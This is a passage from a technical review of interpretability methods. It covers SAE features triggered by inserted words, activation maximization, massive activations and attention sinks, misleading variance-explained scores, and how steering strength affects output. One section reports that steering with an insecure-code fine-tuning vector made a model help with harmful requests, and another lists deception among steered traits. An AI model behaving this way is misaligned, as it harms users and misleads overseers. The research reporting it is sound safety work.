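These gains came with a drop in average accuracy, from 95.4% to 90.9% on hair color and from 98.1% to 97.3% on birds. Choosing mid-range images was also only one of several steps that contributed to the gains. An older method that clusters all the images, also without group labels, reached only 53.7% on the worst group for hair color and 76.2% for birds, which suggests that the mid-range selection helped. The clusters also show that the middle of the range is hard to interpret because it mixes revealing images with borderline and badly photographed ones, so someone has to sort them.

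### Supposed reasoning features and a few inserted words

Sampling more data can't separate two things that nearly always occur together. For example, a language model's written reasoning is full of phrases such as "Let's break down" and "Wait". A feature that responds only to those phrases will be much more active on reasoning than on ordinary text, at every level of activation.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect such features. In its simplified model, a reasoning text adds two things to a network's activations: a fixed cue in one direction and a varying part spread over many others. The penalty that keeps an SAE sparse subtracts a fixed amount from every coordinate and sets the small ones to zero. Suppose the cue and the varying part each have total size 1, the varying part covers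 100 directions, and the penalty subtracts 0.2. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. A typical coordinate of the varying part is only about 0.1, so most of them become zero, and the paper's theorem implies that at most about 5% of that part's squared size survives. Real SAE training is more complicated, but the calculation shows how a penalty for activity can favor a recurring word over the varied reasoning that goes with it.

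To test real features, Ma and colleagues selected the 100 features in each SAE whose activations differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. They found the words and short phrases that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them into web text. In the simplest version, they added three words at the start, scattered them through the text or substituted them for random words. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, the insertions raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features.

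That range includes small effects. A feature counted if its average activation rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations, and two bell curves that far apart still overlap by 92%. Only one of several ways of inserting the words had to have this effect, which also raises the figures. With a threshold of 0.8 standard deviations, usually considered a large effect, between 23 and 66 of the 100 features counted in the main experiments. Still, the average effect of insertion was between 0.52 and 1.47 standard deviations, depending on the combination. The difference between reasoning and web text, which was used to select these features, averaged 0.68 to 1.04. So a few words without any reasoning often had about as much effect as real reasoning text.

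For the features that passed this test, Ma and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for counterexamples. It wrote texts that contained no reasoning but might still activate each feature strongly, and it paraphrased the feature's strongest reasoning examples to try to remove the activation. It found enough counterexamples that none of the 248 features examined qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. This is a demanding standard, because a few deliberately constructed exceptions show that a feature can fail but not how often it fails on ordinary text. The results also don't show that the models lack internal representations of reasoning, which may be spread over many features.

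### Inputs generated to maximize an activation

Researchers can construct a strongly activating example instead of searching a dataset for one. They start from an input such as random noise, calculate which small change would increase the activation most, make that change and repeat. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, review the method, which dates from 2009. Without further constraints, it often produces images that nobody can recognize, and such images can also fool classifiers. One strongly activated a network's "bell pepper" output but looked like a fine-grained colored pattern to people.

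Researchers responded by adding a penalty for unnatural images or by restricting the search to images that a second network could generate. The resulting images were recognizable, and some closely resembled the nine real photographs with the highest activation. But part of the resemblance comes from the second network, which was trained to produce realistic images. A recognizable result is therefore weaker evidence about the first network than it appears.

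A network can process even recognizable generated images differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, generated images for the output classes of a standard classifier and compared the activations they caused in earlier layers with those from photographs. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, activations from a generated cat image were no more similar to those from cat photographs than to those from photographs of other things. The similarity rose only in the last third. The team also built networks in which a unit responded normally to photographs while its generated image showed something unrelated. Because generated images usually cause much higher activations than natural ones, one version used an added component that stayed inactive up to the natural maximum and took over above it.

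They also prove that, for a general neural network, knowing which inputs produce the highest and lowest activations guarantees nothing about the activations in between, because for every function there is another with the same two extremes that differs greatly elsewhere. This is a worst-case result, and actual networks may be more predictable. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well generated images help people predict activations. People saw examples for part of a network and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with generated examples and 92% with natural ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The two photographs came from opposite ends of the activation range, so the test doesn't show how well either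 kind of example predicts moderate activations.

Text is harder to generate this way, because a word can't change by a tiny amount. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, instead replaced one token at a time and favored changes that raised the activation without making the text too improbable. One neuron responded to "for example" and "i.e." in natural text. The generated texts fit that reading, but they also revealed two patterns that a list of natural examples would probably miss. Combinations such as "i.e. for example" activated the neuron more strongly than either phrase alone, and the neuron also responded to the misspelling "exmaple".

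Such a text shows that the neuron responds to these phrases, as it does in ordinary text. It also shows that the response keeps growing when the phrases pile up in a way that few people would write, which is an extrapolation beyond ordinary text. Neither finding tells us much about weaker activations, and below an activation of 5 this neuron responded to many other things.

Whether generated images match a unit's natural examples seems to depend partly on what researchers maximize. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) generated images that strongly activated parts of an image-generating model. One neuron's activation reached 14.3, compared with a normal range of 3 to 5, and the image was a jumble of eyes, noses and fur. An SAE feature reached 10.6, compared with a normal maximum of 3 or 4, but its images showed diagonal strokes, which matched the diagonal composition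 of its natural examples. Other SAE features produced human figures and roses, which also matched their natural examples. An activation well outside the normal range can therefore still have its usual meaning. However, Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the matches by eye and selected the cases they present. They also had to start the search from an image made by steering the model toward the same feature, because starting from noise produced only noise.

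*Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to take a direction and write text that activates it. The training reward was the cosine similarity between the direction and the activations that the text caused in the model under study. The paper tested the trained model on 512 SAE features that it had not seen in training, and took the best of eight generated texts for each feature. That text activated the feature in 89% of cases, and in 31% it did so more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 million tokens. A larger corpus would probably have a higher maximum, so some of the generated texts may be less extreme than the comparison suggests.

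The generated texts often had the right meaning. In a separate test on 334 steering directions for known concepts, another model was given eight texts and picked the concept from ten candidates. It was right for 95.8% of the directions when given generated texts and for 61.4% when given the strongest texts from the corpus. In a limited corpus, even the text that best matches a direction may match it weakly or be about something else.

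For SAE features, natural text led to better descriptions than generated text. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested descriptions written from each kind of example on new passages. Descriptions based on generated texts matched 38% of the passages that activated the feature, while those based on corpus text matched 71%. The descriptions based on generated texts also matched fewer passages that did not activate the feature, so they were accurate but too narrow. The researchers suspected that the generated texts were too similar to one another, but choosing a more varied selection did not close the gap.

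## Massive activations in language models

The strong activations in the last two sections usually responded to something in the input, even when researchers had misnamed it. But some of the largest activations inside a language model, called massive activations, hardly depend on the input. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) use a definition from earlier work, under which a model has massive activations if its largest activation, ignoring signs, is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. In a one-billion-parameter model they trained, the largest was 1,416 and the median was 0.8.

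Massive activations occur in a few fixed entries of the activation vector and on a few tokens in each text, mostly the first token, delimiters such as periods, and words of little meaning such as "of". But in Falcon-7B and two Gemma 3 models, Owen and colleagues also found them on words such as "polished" and "cold".

Whether the first token in a text produces massive activations depends far more on its position than on which token it is. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested seven models by putting each token in a model's vocabulary at the start of a text. In every model, more than 98% of the tokens produced massive activations there, but the same tokens rarely did so later in a text.

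Owen and colleagues tested whether the exact values of massive activations carry information by replacing them with averages from other texts. In Llama 2 7B, perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) stayed at 5.13, but setting the same values to zero raised it to 8,977. The model needs a large value there, but it can be the same value for every text. Some models don't need a large value at all. In Phi-4, for example, zeroing raised perplexity only from 6.08 to 6.23. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models zeroing would harm.

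### How early layers write them

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, and a series of blocks add their outputs to it. Attention blocks bring in information from earlier tokens, while feed-forward blocks work on each token separately. Sun and colleagues traced the massive activations of Llama 2 7B to the fourth of its 64 blocks, a feed-forward block. It multiplies pairs of weighted sums of its input, so its output can grow with the square of the input. For a few entries of the vector, the output is approximately

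λ × (s · h)²,

where h is the block's input, s is a fixed direction and λ is an unusually large number. A token whose input reaches ten times as far along s gets an output a hundred times as large. The affected entries share nearly the same s, so they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so attention applies the same linear transformation to it in every text, which pushes it toward s. Periods and newlines reach s in a similar way because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers. The blocks that follow add much smaller values, so the spike remains until a late block (the 62nd in Llama 2 7B) adds a value of similar size and opposite sign.

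Massive activations can form without the squaring, but less efficiently. When Sun and colleagues trained models with purely linear feed-forward blocks, the activations built up over several layers and reached about 700, compared with 3,818 in the standard design.

### Normalization and attention sinks

Before each block processes a vector, a normalization step divides it by its length and multiplies it by the square root of the number of entries. For example, a vector might have 4,096 entries, with two spikes of 1,500 and 1,000 and the rest of size 1. Its length is about 1,804, so normalization multiplies every entry by 64/1,804, or about 0.035. The spikes become 53 and 35, and the other entries shrink to 0.035, whereas they would have stayed at 1 on a token without spikes.

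The block therefore receives almost nothing specific to the token. Two tokens with these same spikes but otherwise unrelated vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.998 after normalization. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, once the spike had appeared, the first token's vector pointed in nearly the same direction for different inputs and stayed that way through the middle layers.

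Attention heads can use such a constant vector as a default. A head compares a query from the current token with a key from each available token, and turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. As *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) points out, a head therefore can't output zero when it has nothing useful to add. It can get close by putting most of its weight on a token whose contribution is tiny. Tokens that attract attention this way are called attention sinks. Because a massive-activation token has a near-constant key, a head can easily learn to use it as a sink. Shi and colleagues found that sinks begin in the layer right after the massive activations emerge.

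The size of the spikes is a poor guide to how much the model uses sinks. When Sun and colleagues switched off weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, but their measure of sinks fell from 46% to 34% and perplexity got slightly worse. In the example above, doubling both spikes leaves them at 53 and 35 after normalization and only shrinks the other entries further, which may be why extra size has so little effect.

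Sinks can also exist without massive activations. With an extra normalization step after each block, the largest activation fell to 520 while the sink measure stayed at 45%, and perplexity improved slightly. A gate that let each head reduce its own output removed most of the sinks and most of the massive activations. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two occur together because of common design choices, and that a model can work without either.

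Other attempts to prevent the spikes by changing the model's design have had mixed results. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that the spikes don't form when a model has explicit bias parameters to do the same job. Owen and colleagues confirmed this for GPT-2, but in their one-billion-parameter Llama model the largest activation was 1,512 with the biases and 1,416 without them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that in small models with a separate, protected channel for the final answer, the spikes reappeared in that channel.

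### Why 99.96% of variance explained can be a poor score

Massive activations cause problems for SAEs because a few huge values can dominate any average of squares. Suppose one token in 100 has a value of 3,000 along some direction and the others have values near zero. The variance along that direction is about 0.01 × 0.99 × 3,000², or 89,100. If the variances along all other directions add up to 2,750, this one direction accounts for 97% of the total variance.

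Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that real models look like this. They trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models, where 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component. The usual quality score for an SAE is variance explained, the share of the activations' variance that its reconstruction captures. Write w for the dominant direction's share of the variance, and E for the fraction that the SAE fails to explain. Then

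E(total) = w × E(dominant) + (1 − w) × E(rest).

Errors along the dominant direction are so costly in training that SAEs learn to reproduce it almost perfectly. With E(dominant) close to zero, the first term disappears, and

E(rest) / E(total) ≈ 1 / (1 − w).

For w = 0.97, the factor is 1/0.03, or about 33. An SAE that explains 99.5% of the variance therefore misses about 17% of the variance outside the dominant direction. An SAE that captured only the dominant direction would still explain 97% of the total variance.

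The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in the models that Delisle and Tan measured. For GPT-2, with w = 0.9685, the measured factor was 31.7. For Qwen-2.5-7B, it was about 890, so an SAE that explained 99.96% of the total variance missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Qwen's SAEs scored worst of all the models outside that direction, even though their reported score was the best.

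Many published SAEs avoid most of this error through preprocessing. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, which rescale each token's activations first, have a factor of only 1.03. The Qwen Scope SAEs had a median factor of 99 on all tokens, but their developers had removed tokens with extreme activations from the training data, so such tokens are out-of-distribution. When Delisle and Tan left out the most extreme 0.8% of tokens at the early and middle layers, the factor fell to about 1.03.

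### The most important features are the least reproducible

Researchers often rank SAE features by importance, measured by how much worse the model's predictions get when they set a feature to zero. In GPT-2, removing one feature could raise perplexity by 17%. One might expect such important features to reappear if someone retrained the SAE with different random starting values.

In the five most affected models, Delisle and Tan found that the most important features recurred less often than features chosen at random. They counted a feature as recurring if the SAE from a second run had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match, compared with at most about 27 of 50 random features.

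| Model | Variance in one direction | Top 50 that recur | All features that recur | Top 50 that recur after removing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 5.5% | 46.6% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 6.0% | 62.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6.0% | 47.8% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 39.5% | 66.2% | 94.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 87.0% | 58.1% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 92.0% | 58.1% | 94.5% |

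Below the very top of the ranking, more important features are somewhat more likely to recur. In GPT-2, 60% of the 300 most important features recurred, compared with 47% of all features. Only 46% of the top 150 recurred, and 5.5% of the top 50. This is consistent with *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), which found that stable features carry most of the useful signal and unstable ones have little individual effect. That pattern can hold across thousands of features even though the top 50 are an exception.

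### How features share out one direction

An SAE can represent the dominant direction with one feature that points exactly along it, or with several features that each point partly along it, as long as their other components cancel. Delisle and Tan call these partly aligned features tiles.

The simplest case has two tiles. Let v be the dominant direction and u any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1, and let the tiles be

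0.2v + 0.98u and 0.2v − 0.98u.

To reconstruct a value of 1,000 along v, each of the two tiles needs an activation of 2,500. Each then contributes 500 along v. One also adds 2,450 along u and the other subtracts the same amount, so the u components cancel and the sum is exactly 1,000v.

Setting one tile to zero makes the reconstruction lose 500 along v and gain an error of 2,450 along u, for a squared error of 6.25 million. Removing both tiles eliminates the whole signal but gives a squared error of only 1 million. Each tile therefore looks extremely important when removed alone, mainly because it was canceling the other's component along u.

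The choice of u was arbitrary, so a second training run could use a different perpendicular direction and reconstruct the signal just as well. Its tiles would have a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the first pair. The main experiments used TopK SAEs, whose training doesn't penalize large activations and therefore doesn't favor the single aligned feature.

The trained SAEs had between 38 and 106 tiles per model, about 1% of all features in use. At most 2.6% of the tiles recurred. To check the role of cancellation, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature perpendicular to the dominant direction, which left the reconstruction of that direction intact. In four of the affected models, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature.

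Part of the instability comes from setting features to zero, a value that a tile would not normally have on a massive-activation token. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each active feature's value with another of its own nonzero values, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred without any other change. Only 27.5% recurred in the same test on Pythia-1.4B, so a more natural intervention doesn't solve the problem in general.

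### Removing the direction or penalizing size

Delisle and Tan's main fix is to subtract the dominant direction from the activations before training the SAE, then add it back to the SAE's output. In the models with the problem, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The SAEs also reconstructed the rest of the activations better, because they no longer used about 63 of their 64 active features on the dominant direction whenever a massive activation occurred. In Qwen, the error outside the dominant direction fell by 34%, and the harm from running the model on the SAE's reconstruction fell by 44%. In the other models, these reductions were at most 5% and 11%.

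For an existing SAE, it is enough to exclude from the ranking features that partly align with the dominant direction. This removes fewer than 4% of features, and between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 recur. In GPT-2, their average effect on the model's loss is about a seventh of that of the original top 50.

Penalizing the size of activations also makes the top features more consistent between runs. In the two-tile example, the activations add up to 5,000, while a single aligned feature needs only 1,000, so the penalty favors features closer to the dominant direction. In GPT-2, adding the penalty raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred between runs from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed reconstruction error by less than 1%. But the number of partly aligned features rose from 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. Their greater consistency between runs doesn't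 make them informative about the text.

Leaving out the first token is simpler but less reliable. It reduced the dominant direction's share of variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen because its massive activations also occur later in the text.

The two Gemma 2 models didn't have the reproducibility problem. Their most important features recurred far more often than the average feature, as the usual assumption predicts. A single direction held only 70% to 78% of the variance, and across the models tested, the larger this share was, the fewer top features recurred. Gemma's massive activations depend on the special token that marks the beginning of a text. Without this token, the direction's share in Gemma-2-2B fell from 77% to 9%. With the token present, variance explained is still misleading for these models, but by a factor of 3.3 to 4.5 instead of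 30 or 890.

### High-norm patches in vision models

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and treat each one as a token. A few patches, often in uninformative background areas, get far longer activation vectors than the rest. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (Lu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) found about two or three of these patches per image, which acted as attention sinks. Masking them caused other patches to take over this role in a roughly fixed order. A long vector here mostly means that the network uses the patch as an attention sink, not that the patch shows something important.

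Delisle and Tan found the same scoring problem in DINOv2, a widely used vision model. One direction had 96% of the variance in its patches, and SAEs missed 1.3% of the total variance but 34% of the variance outside that direction. In a version of DINOv2 trained with registers, extra tokens that can serve the same function as the high-norm patches, the top direction had only 4% of the variance. The SAEs' error outside the top direction rose only from 34% to 44% in this version, but their reported error over all the variance rose from 1.3% to 43%, which exaggerates how much worse they did.

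### Working parts with little content

One reply is that massive activations contribute to the model's performance, so a method that ranks them as important is right. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) give evidence of that contribution in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*. In a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, setting the four largest activations to zero cut accuracy from 63% to 26%, while zeroing four random ones made no real difference. Zeroing the largest four also cut the share of predictions that survived small adversarial changes to the input from 59% to 2%. They argue that massive activations make a network more robust by moving its internal states away from the points where its response changes abruptly, and they found similar spikes in networks that aren't transformers.

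Delisle and Tan's own tests also show that the dominant direction matters. Replacing each token's value along it with the overall average raised the loss of Llama-3.1-8B from 2.60 to 4.61, and that of Qwen from 2.58 to 8.44. Yet the direction contains little information about what a text says. Delisle and Tan trained probes on four text classification tasks, such as judging sentiment and sorting news by topic. Probes given only the dominant direction averaged 38% to 40% accuracy, barely better than the roughly 35% expected from random guessing. Probes given the full activations reached 79% to 86%, and removing the dominant direction left their accuracy almost unchanged.

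The reply is correct about the direction, but it doesn't justify the ranking of individual features. Most of the damage from removing a tile comes from breaking the cancellation, which results from how the SAE divided the signal, not from how the model works.

The ranking also matters when changing a model's behavior. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five features from the top 50, using values from a sentence with a different subject. With the original ranking, this never worked in Pythia-1.4B. It worked 32% of the time after they excluded the partly aligned features, and 37.5% of the time with SAEs trained without the dominant direction. In GPT-2 and Qwen, the success rate rose from zero to less than 10%. In Gemma-2-2B, it was about 64% with every ranking.

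## Raising the steering strength

Massive activations arise while a model runs normally. In steering, a researcher chooses how much to change the activations, which may give them values that no input would ever produce.

The most common steering vector is the difference between two averages. To make a model's answers more joyful, for example, a researcher collects some texts that express joy and others that don't, runs the model on all of them and records its activations at one layer. The steering vector is

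v = (average activation on the joyful texts) − (average activation on the other texts).

The subtraction cancels much of what the two groups share, such as their language and format. When the model answers a new prompt, the researcher replaces the activation h at that layer with

h + αv,

where α is the steering strength. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, used 500 generated texts on each side. Their comparison texts either expressed the opposite of the concept or were whatever the model wrote from an empty prompt.

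Researchers expect a larger α to produce more of the behavior because many concepts seem to correspond to directions in activation space. This idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. If the position along a direction measures how much of a concept is present, doubling α doubles the amount added. In the simplest model, each unit of strength adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the behavior. If that amount is 1, a behavior that starts at 10% rises to 23%, 45% and 69% at strengths of 1, 2 and 3.

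Over a limited range, steering can work much like this. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports an experiment on a small Qwen model with 60 messages from users who wanted recognition, not feedback. Without steering, the model responded as they wanted 65% of the time. This rose to 82% at a strength of 0.5 and 98% at 1. At 1.5 the text became incoherent, and the paper left those results out.

### Why the same α can be a small or a large push

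The effect of α depends on the length, or norm, of the activation it changes. Suppose v has length 1 and is perpendicular to h, and α is 10. If h has length 10, adding αv turns the activation by 45 degrees and makes it 41% longer. If h has length 100, the same addition turns it by less than 6 degrees and lengthens it by 0.5%. In general, if h has length r and its cosine similarity with v is c, the similarity after steering is

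(rc + α) / √(r² + 2αrc + α²).

Activation lengths differ between layers, models and even tokens, so a steering strength that works in one place may do nothing or ruin the text in another. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) found in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* that lengths vary much more in Gemma than in most Llama and Qwen models.

Another experiment tested whether concepts depend on an activation's angle or its length. Across seven models and four datasets, probes given only the activation's direction did about as well as probes given the full activation, while probes given only its length were close to chance. The angle is therefore a better measure of how far steering has moved the concept than the steering strength α.

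Studies also use different units, so their steering strengths can't be compared directly. *They Infer What You Meant* multiplies α by the layer's average activation length. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, scale v so that α = 1 equals the average distance between the two groups of examples. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, got coherent text from Llama 3.3 70B only for strengths between −0.4 and 0.4, but they steered every layer at once. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used strengths up to 200.

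### Trait expression rises, then falls

Anthropic's *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024) varied the strength of 29 SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet, many of them related to social bias. Steering between about −5 and 5, in the paper's units, changed the model's answers on bias tests without much harm to its general abilities. Beyond that range, the model could become unusable. Some features had side effects even within the range. For instance, steering a feature for awareness of gender bias also changed the model's measured age bias.

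Bas and Novak (2025) ran a broader test in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, covering 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviors included personality traits, public figures, personas (such as pirates), misaligned behaviors (such as deception), and style (such as capital letters). The researchers built a vector for each behavior, tried strengths from 1 to 20, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100.

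Trait expression peaked at low to moderate steering strengths and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, nearly to zero at the highest strengths. A minority of traits, mostly related to style or format, benefited from stronger steering, probably because text can be double-spaced even when it is too incoherent to express a vegan's argument. Steering wasn't reliable even for style, since steering toward capital letters often worked less well than asking for them.

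Raising the steering strength also can't supply knowledge. Steering scored 91 on personality traits, compared with 88 for prompting the same model to play the part. Steering scored only 51 on public figures such as Marie Curie, compared with 89 for prompting.

The steering strength at which text quality collapses can depend on the target. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that text broke down at lower strengths and more steeply when researchers steered a model toward an extreme persona than toward neutral behavior. A limit found while suppressing a trait may therefore be too high for amplifying it.

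### Fewer harmful answers because fewer answers make sense

Broken output can make a model look safer when researchers count bad behavior. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code, which also made it more willing to help with unrelated harmful requests. They ran the original and retrained models on the same prompts and used the average difference in activations as a steering vector for the original model. They gave the steered model 313 harmful requests and counted the harmful answers that a judge model scored above 50 out of 100 for coherence.

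At strength 1, there was one such answer. The share of such answers rose to 37% at strength 2.5, then fell to 13% at 3 and zero at 5. All 313 answers were coherent at strength 1, but only 63 were at strength 3 and 4 at strength 5, so the model had not become safer at the higher strengths. One answer at strength 3 began with the same formatting marker four times, and at strength 5 the same request produced only markers for a line break and the end of a text.

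Of the 63 coherent answers at strength 3, 40 (63%) were harmful, compared with 0.3% at strength 1. These 63 answers may not be typical, so the same rate may not hold for the other 250 requests. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that the model was returning to safe behavior. A count of bad behavior under steering is hard to interpret without the number of coherent answers.

The effect of a strength of 3 also depended on which layers Cao and colleagues steered. The sweep above changed the first 16 of the model's 64 layers. In their main comparison, they changed only layers 22 to 25, and a strength of 3 produced coherent harmful answers to 23% of the same requests. A separate comparison of layers, apparently with the same settings, gave 34%, so differences of about ten percentage points may not mean much here.

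### Leaving the range of natural activations

A common explanation for the decline is that strong steering pushes activations out of the region that later layers learned to process. Natural activations seem to occupy a small part of the available space, which researchers often picture as a thin curved sheet, or manifold. Steering moves activations in a straight line, so a large enough push takes them off the sheet.

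In an example from *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a language model's predictions about numbers follow a normal distribution. The researchers tried to move its mean from 300 to 500 while keeping its standard deviation at 100. They moved the activations part of the way along a straight line from the average for a mean of 300 to the average for a mean of 700. But the natural activations for the means in between lie on a curve. The straight line left this curve, and the predictions were too spread out by the time their mean reached 500. Following the curve kept the standard deviation close to 100. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) also reports more natural behavior along curved paths than along straight ones. Even a moderate push in a straight line between two natural activations can therefore produce unnatural ones.

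*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns the off-manifold explanation into formulas. Each question has two answers, one showing the target concept and one showing its opposite. Preference is the log of the ratio of the model's probabilities for the two answers. Utility is the log-odds that the model produces either one, which is a narrow measure of competence because a third answer might be just as good.

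Xu and colleagues write the steering strength as m. They assume that the later layers' ability to process an activation, which they call its validity, lies between 0 and 1 and decays with distance from the manifold. For positive m, the average validity is

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)² / L₊)^(−p₊).

Here m₊ is the strength at which the straight path meets the manifold, L₊ sets how far validity extends around that point, and p₊ sets how fast it decays. Negative strengths have their own three values. The two log-odds are then

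preference = (α_p m + β_p) × D_p(m) + b_p

utility = β_u × D_u(m) + b_u,

where D_p and D_u are separately fitted versions of D. In this notation, α_p measures how well the steering vector lines up with the preference direction, β_p and β_u describe the starting point, and b_p and b_u are constants. Utility has no term that grows with m, because the model assumes that steering affects it only through the loss of validity.

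Near m₊, validity is close to 1 and preference grows linearly. Far from m₊, D_p shrinks in proportion to m^(−2p₊), so the product m × D_p(m) eventually peaks and falls if p₊ is above one half, and levels off if p₊ is exactly one half. Xu and colleagues typically saw preference rise, bend and then flatten, while utility was highest near zero and declined in both directions.

A toy formula with only one variable shows the trade-off:

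effect = m × exp(−m²/8).

The first factor is the push, and the second plays the role of validity.

| Strength m | Validity | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The effect's slope is exp(−m²/8) × (1 − m²/4), which is zero at m = 2, so the effect peaks there. At that point, validity has fallen by 39%. Keeping validity at 0.9 or higher limits the strength to about 0.92, which still gives 68% of the maximum effect. An effect of 0.54 is ambiguous because it occurs both at a strength of about 0.56, where validity is 0.96, and at a strength of 4.

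The formulas of Xu and colleagues explained more than 95% of the variation in their measurements in most settings, across two models and several ways of changing the models. However, a preference curve has up to nine adjustable numbers, and many smooth curves with that many would fit. Xu and colleagues also inferred validity from the model's outputs and didn't measure how far its activations were from natural ones, so the results support the shape of the curve more than the proposed cause.

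### Other explanations for the decline

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a rise and fall without assuming a manifold. In their simplified model, each next token has a number M, measuring on a log scale how much more likely the token is after texts that show the concept than after the other texts. Steering with strength α multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

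Suppose "glad" has M = 1 and a starting probability of 1.9%, "ecstatic" has M = 2 and starts at 0.1%, and all other tokens have M = 0.

| Strength α | "glad" | "ecstatic" | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 98% |
| 2 | 12% | 5% | 83% |
| 4 | 21% | 60% | 20% |
| 6 | 4% | 95% | 1% |

The probability of "glad" rises and then falls because that of "ecstatic" grows faster. The total probability of joyful words never declines, but by α = 6 the model produces little except "ecstatic".

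In a real transformer, a very large αv also makes the prompt's contribution very small after normalization, much as a massive activation does to the rest of a token's vector. If αv is ten times as long as h, the steered activations for two unrelated prompts can have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as α approaches infinity, the output comes to depend only on v.

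Their experiments on eleven language models mostly matched the theory. The probabilities of individual tokens rose and fell, and a few tokens came to dominate at very high strengths. The prediction error on ordinary text grew roughly with α² at first and then leveled off. The share of answers that a judge model marked as showing the concept mostly rose along an S-shaped curve, except in some cases where punctuation displaced other tokens.

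This seems to conflict with the peak that Bas and Novak found, but part of the difference may come from the scoring. The judge used by Taimeskhanov and colleagues gave a yes-or-no label for whether the concept was present, so the answer "happy happy happy" might well count as a yes. Bas and Novak had trait expression scored from 0 to 100, and broken text may score low on that scale.

The off-manifold and token explanations are compatible, but one result counts against the simplest off-manifold account, in which any unnatural activation is harmful. On that account, steering should work best when it rotates an activation without changing its length. Aparin and Gaintseva found that this is true only up to a point. When they rotated activations until their cosine similarity with the steering direction was 0.7, making them 20% longer gave more fluent predictions than keeping their original length.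 Across their experiments, modest increases in length reduced perplexity by up to a factor of 1.8 with little change in the steering effect. They suggest that a longer activation leaves more room for other information. At a similarity of 0.7, if the activation keeps its original length, the part unrelated to the concept is 71% of that length. Making the activation 20% longer raises this to 86%.

The steering vector may also contain more than the intended concept, because it includes everything that differed on average between the two groups of examples. If the honest examples are also blunter, steering toward honesty will add bluntness. These extra features would cause side effects even at low strengths, when the activations still look natural. Leaving the manifold should instead do little damage at low strengths and much more at higher ones. Measuring side effects at several small strengths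 can therefore help tell the two causes apart.

Random error in v causes a similar problem, because raising α multiplies the error as well as the signal. For the vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors built from more examples worked at higher strengths before quality collapsed. This suggests that some of the damage at high strength comes from a poor estimate of the direction.

The right direction may also vary with the context. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 behaviors in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and found that steering was more reliable for a behavior when the activation differences between its paired examples pointed in similar directions. If a vector helps on 80% of prompts and pushes the other 20% the wrong way, raising α can improve the average while making those failures worse. Frising and Balcells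 found that their personality vectors reliably shifted the model's choices between fixed statements, but had little influence when answers were open-ended or the prompt contained additional context.

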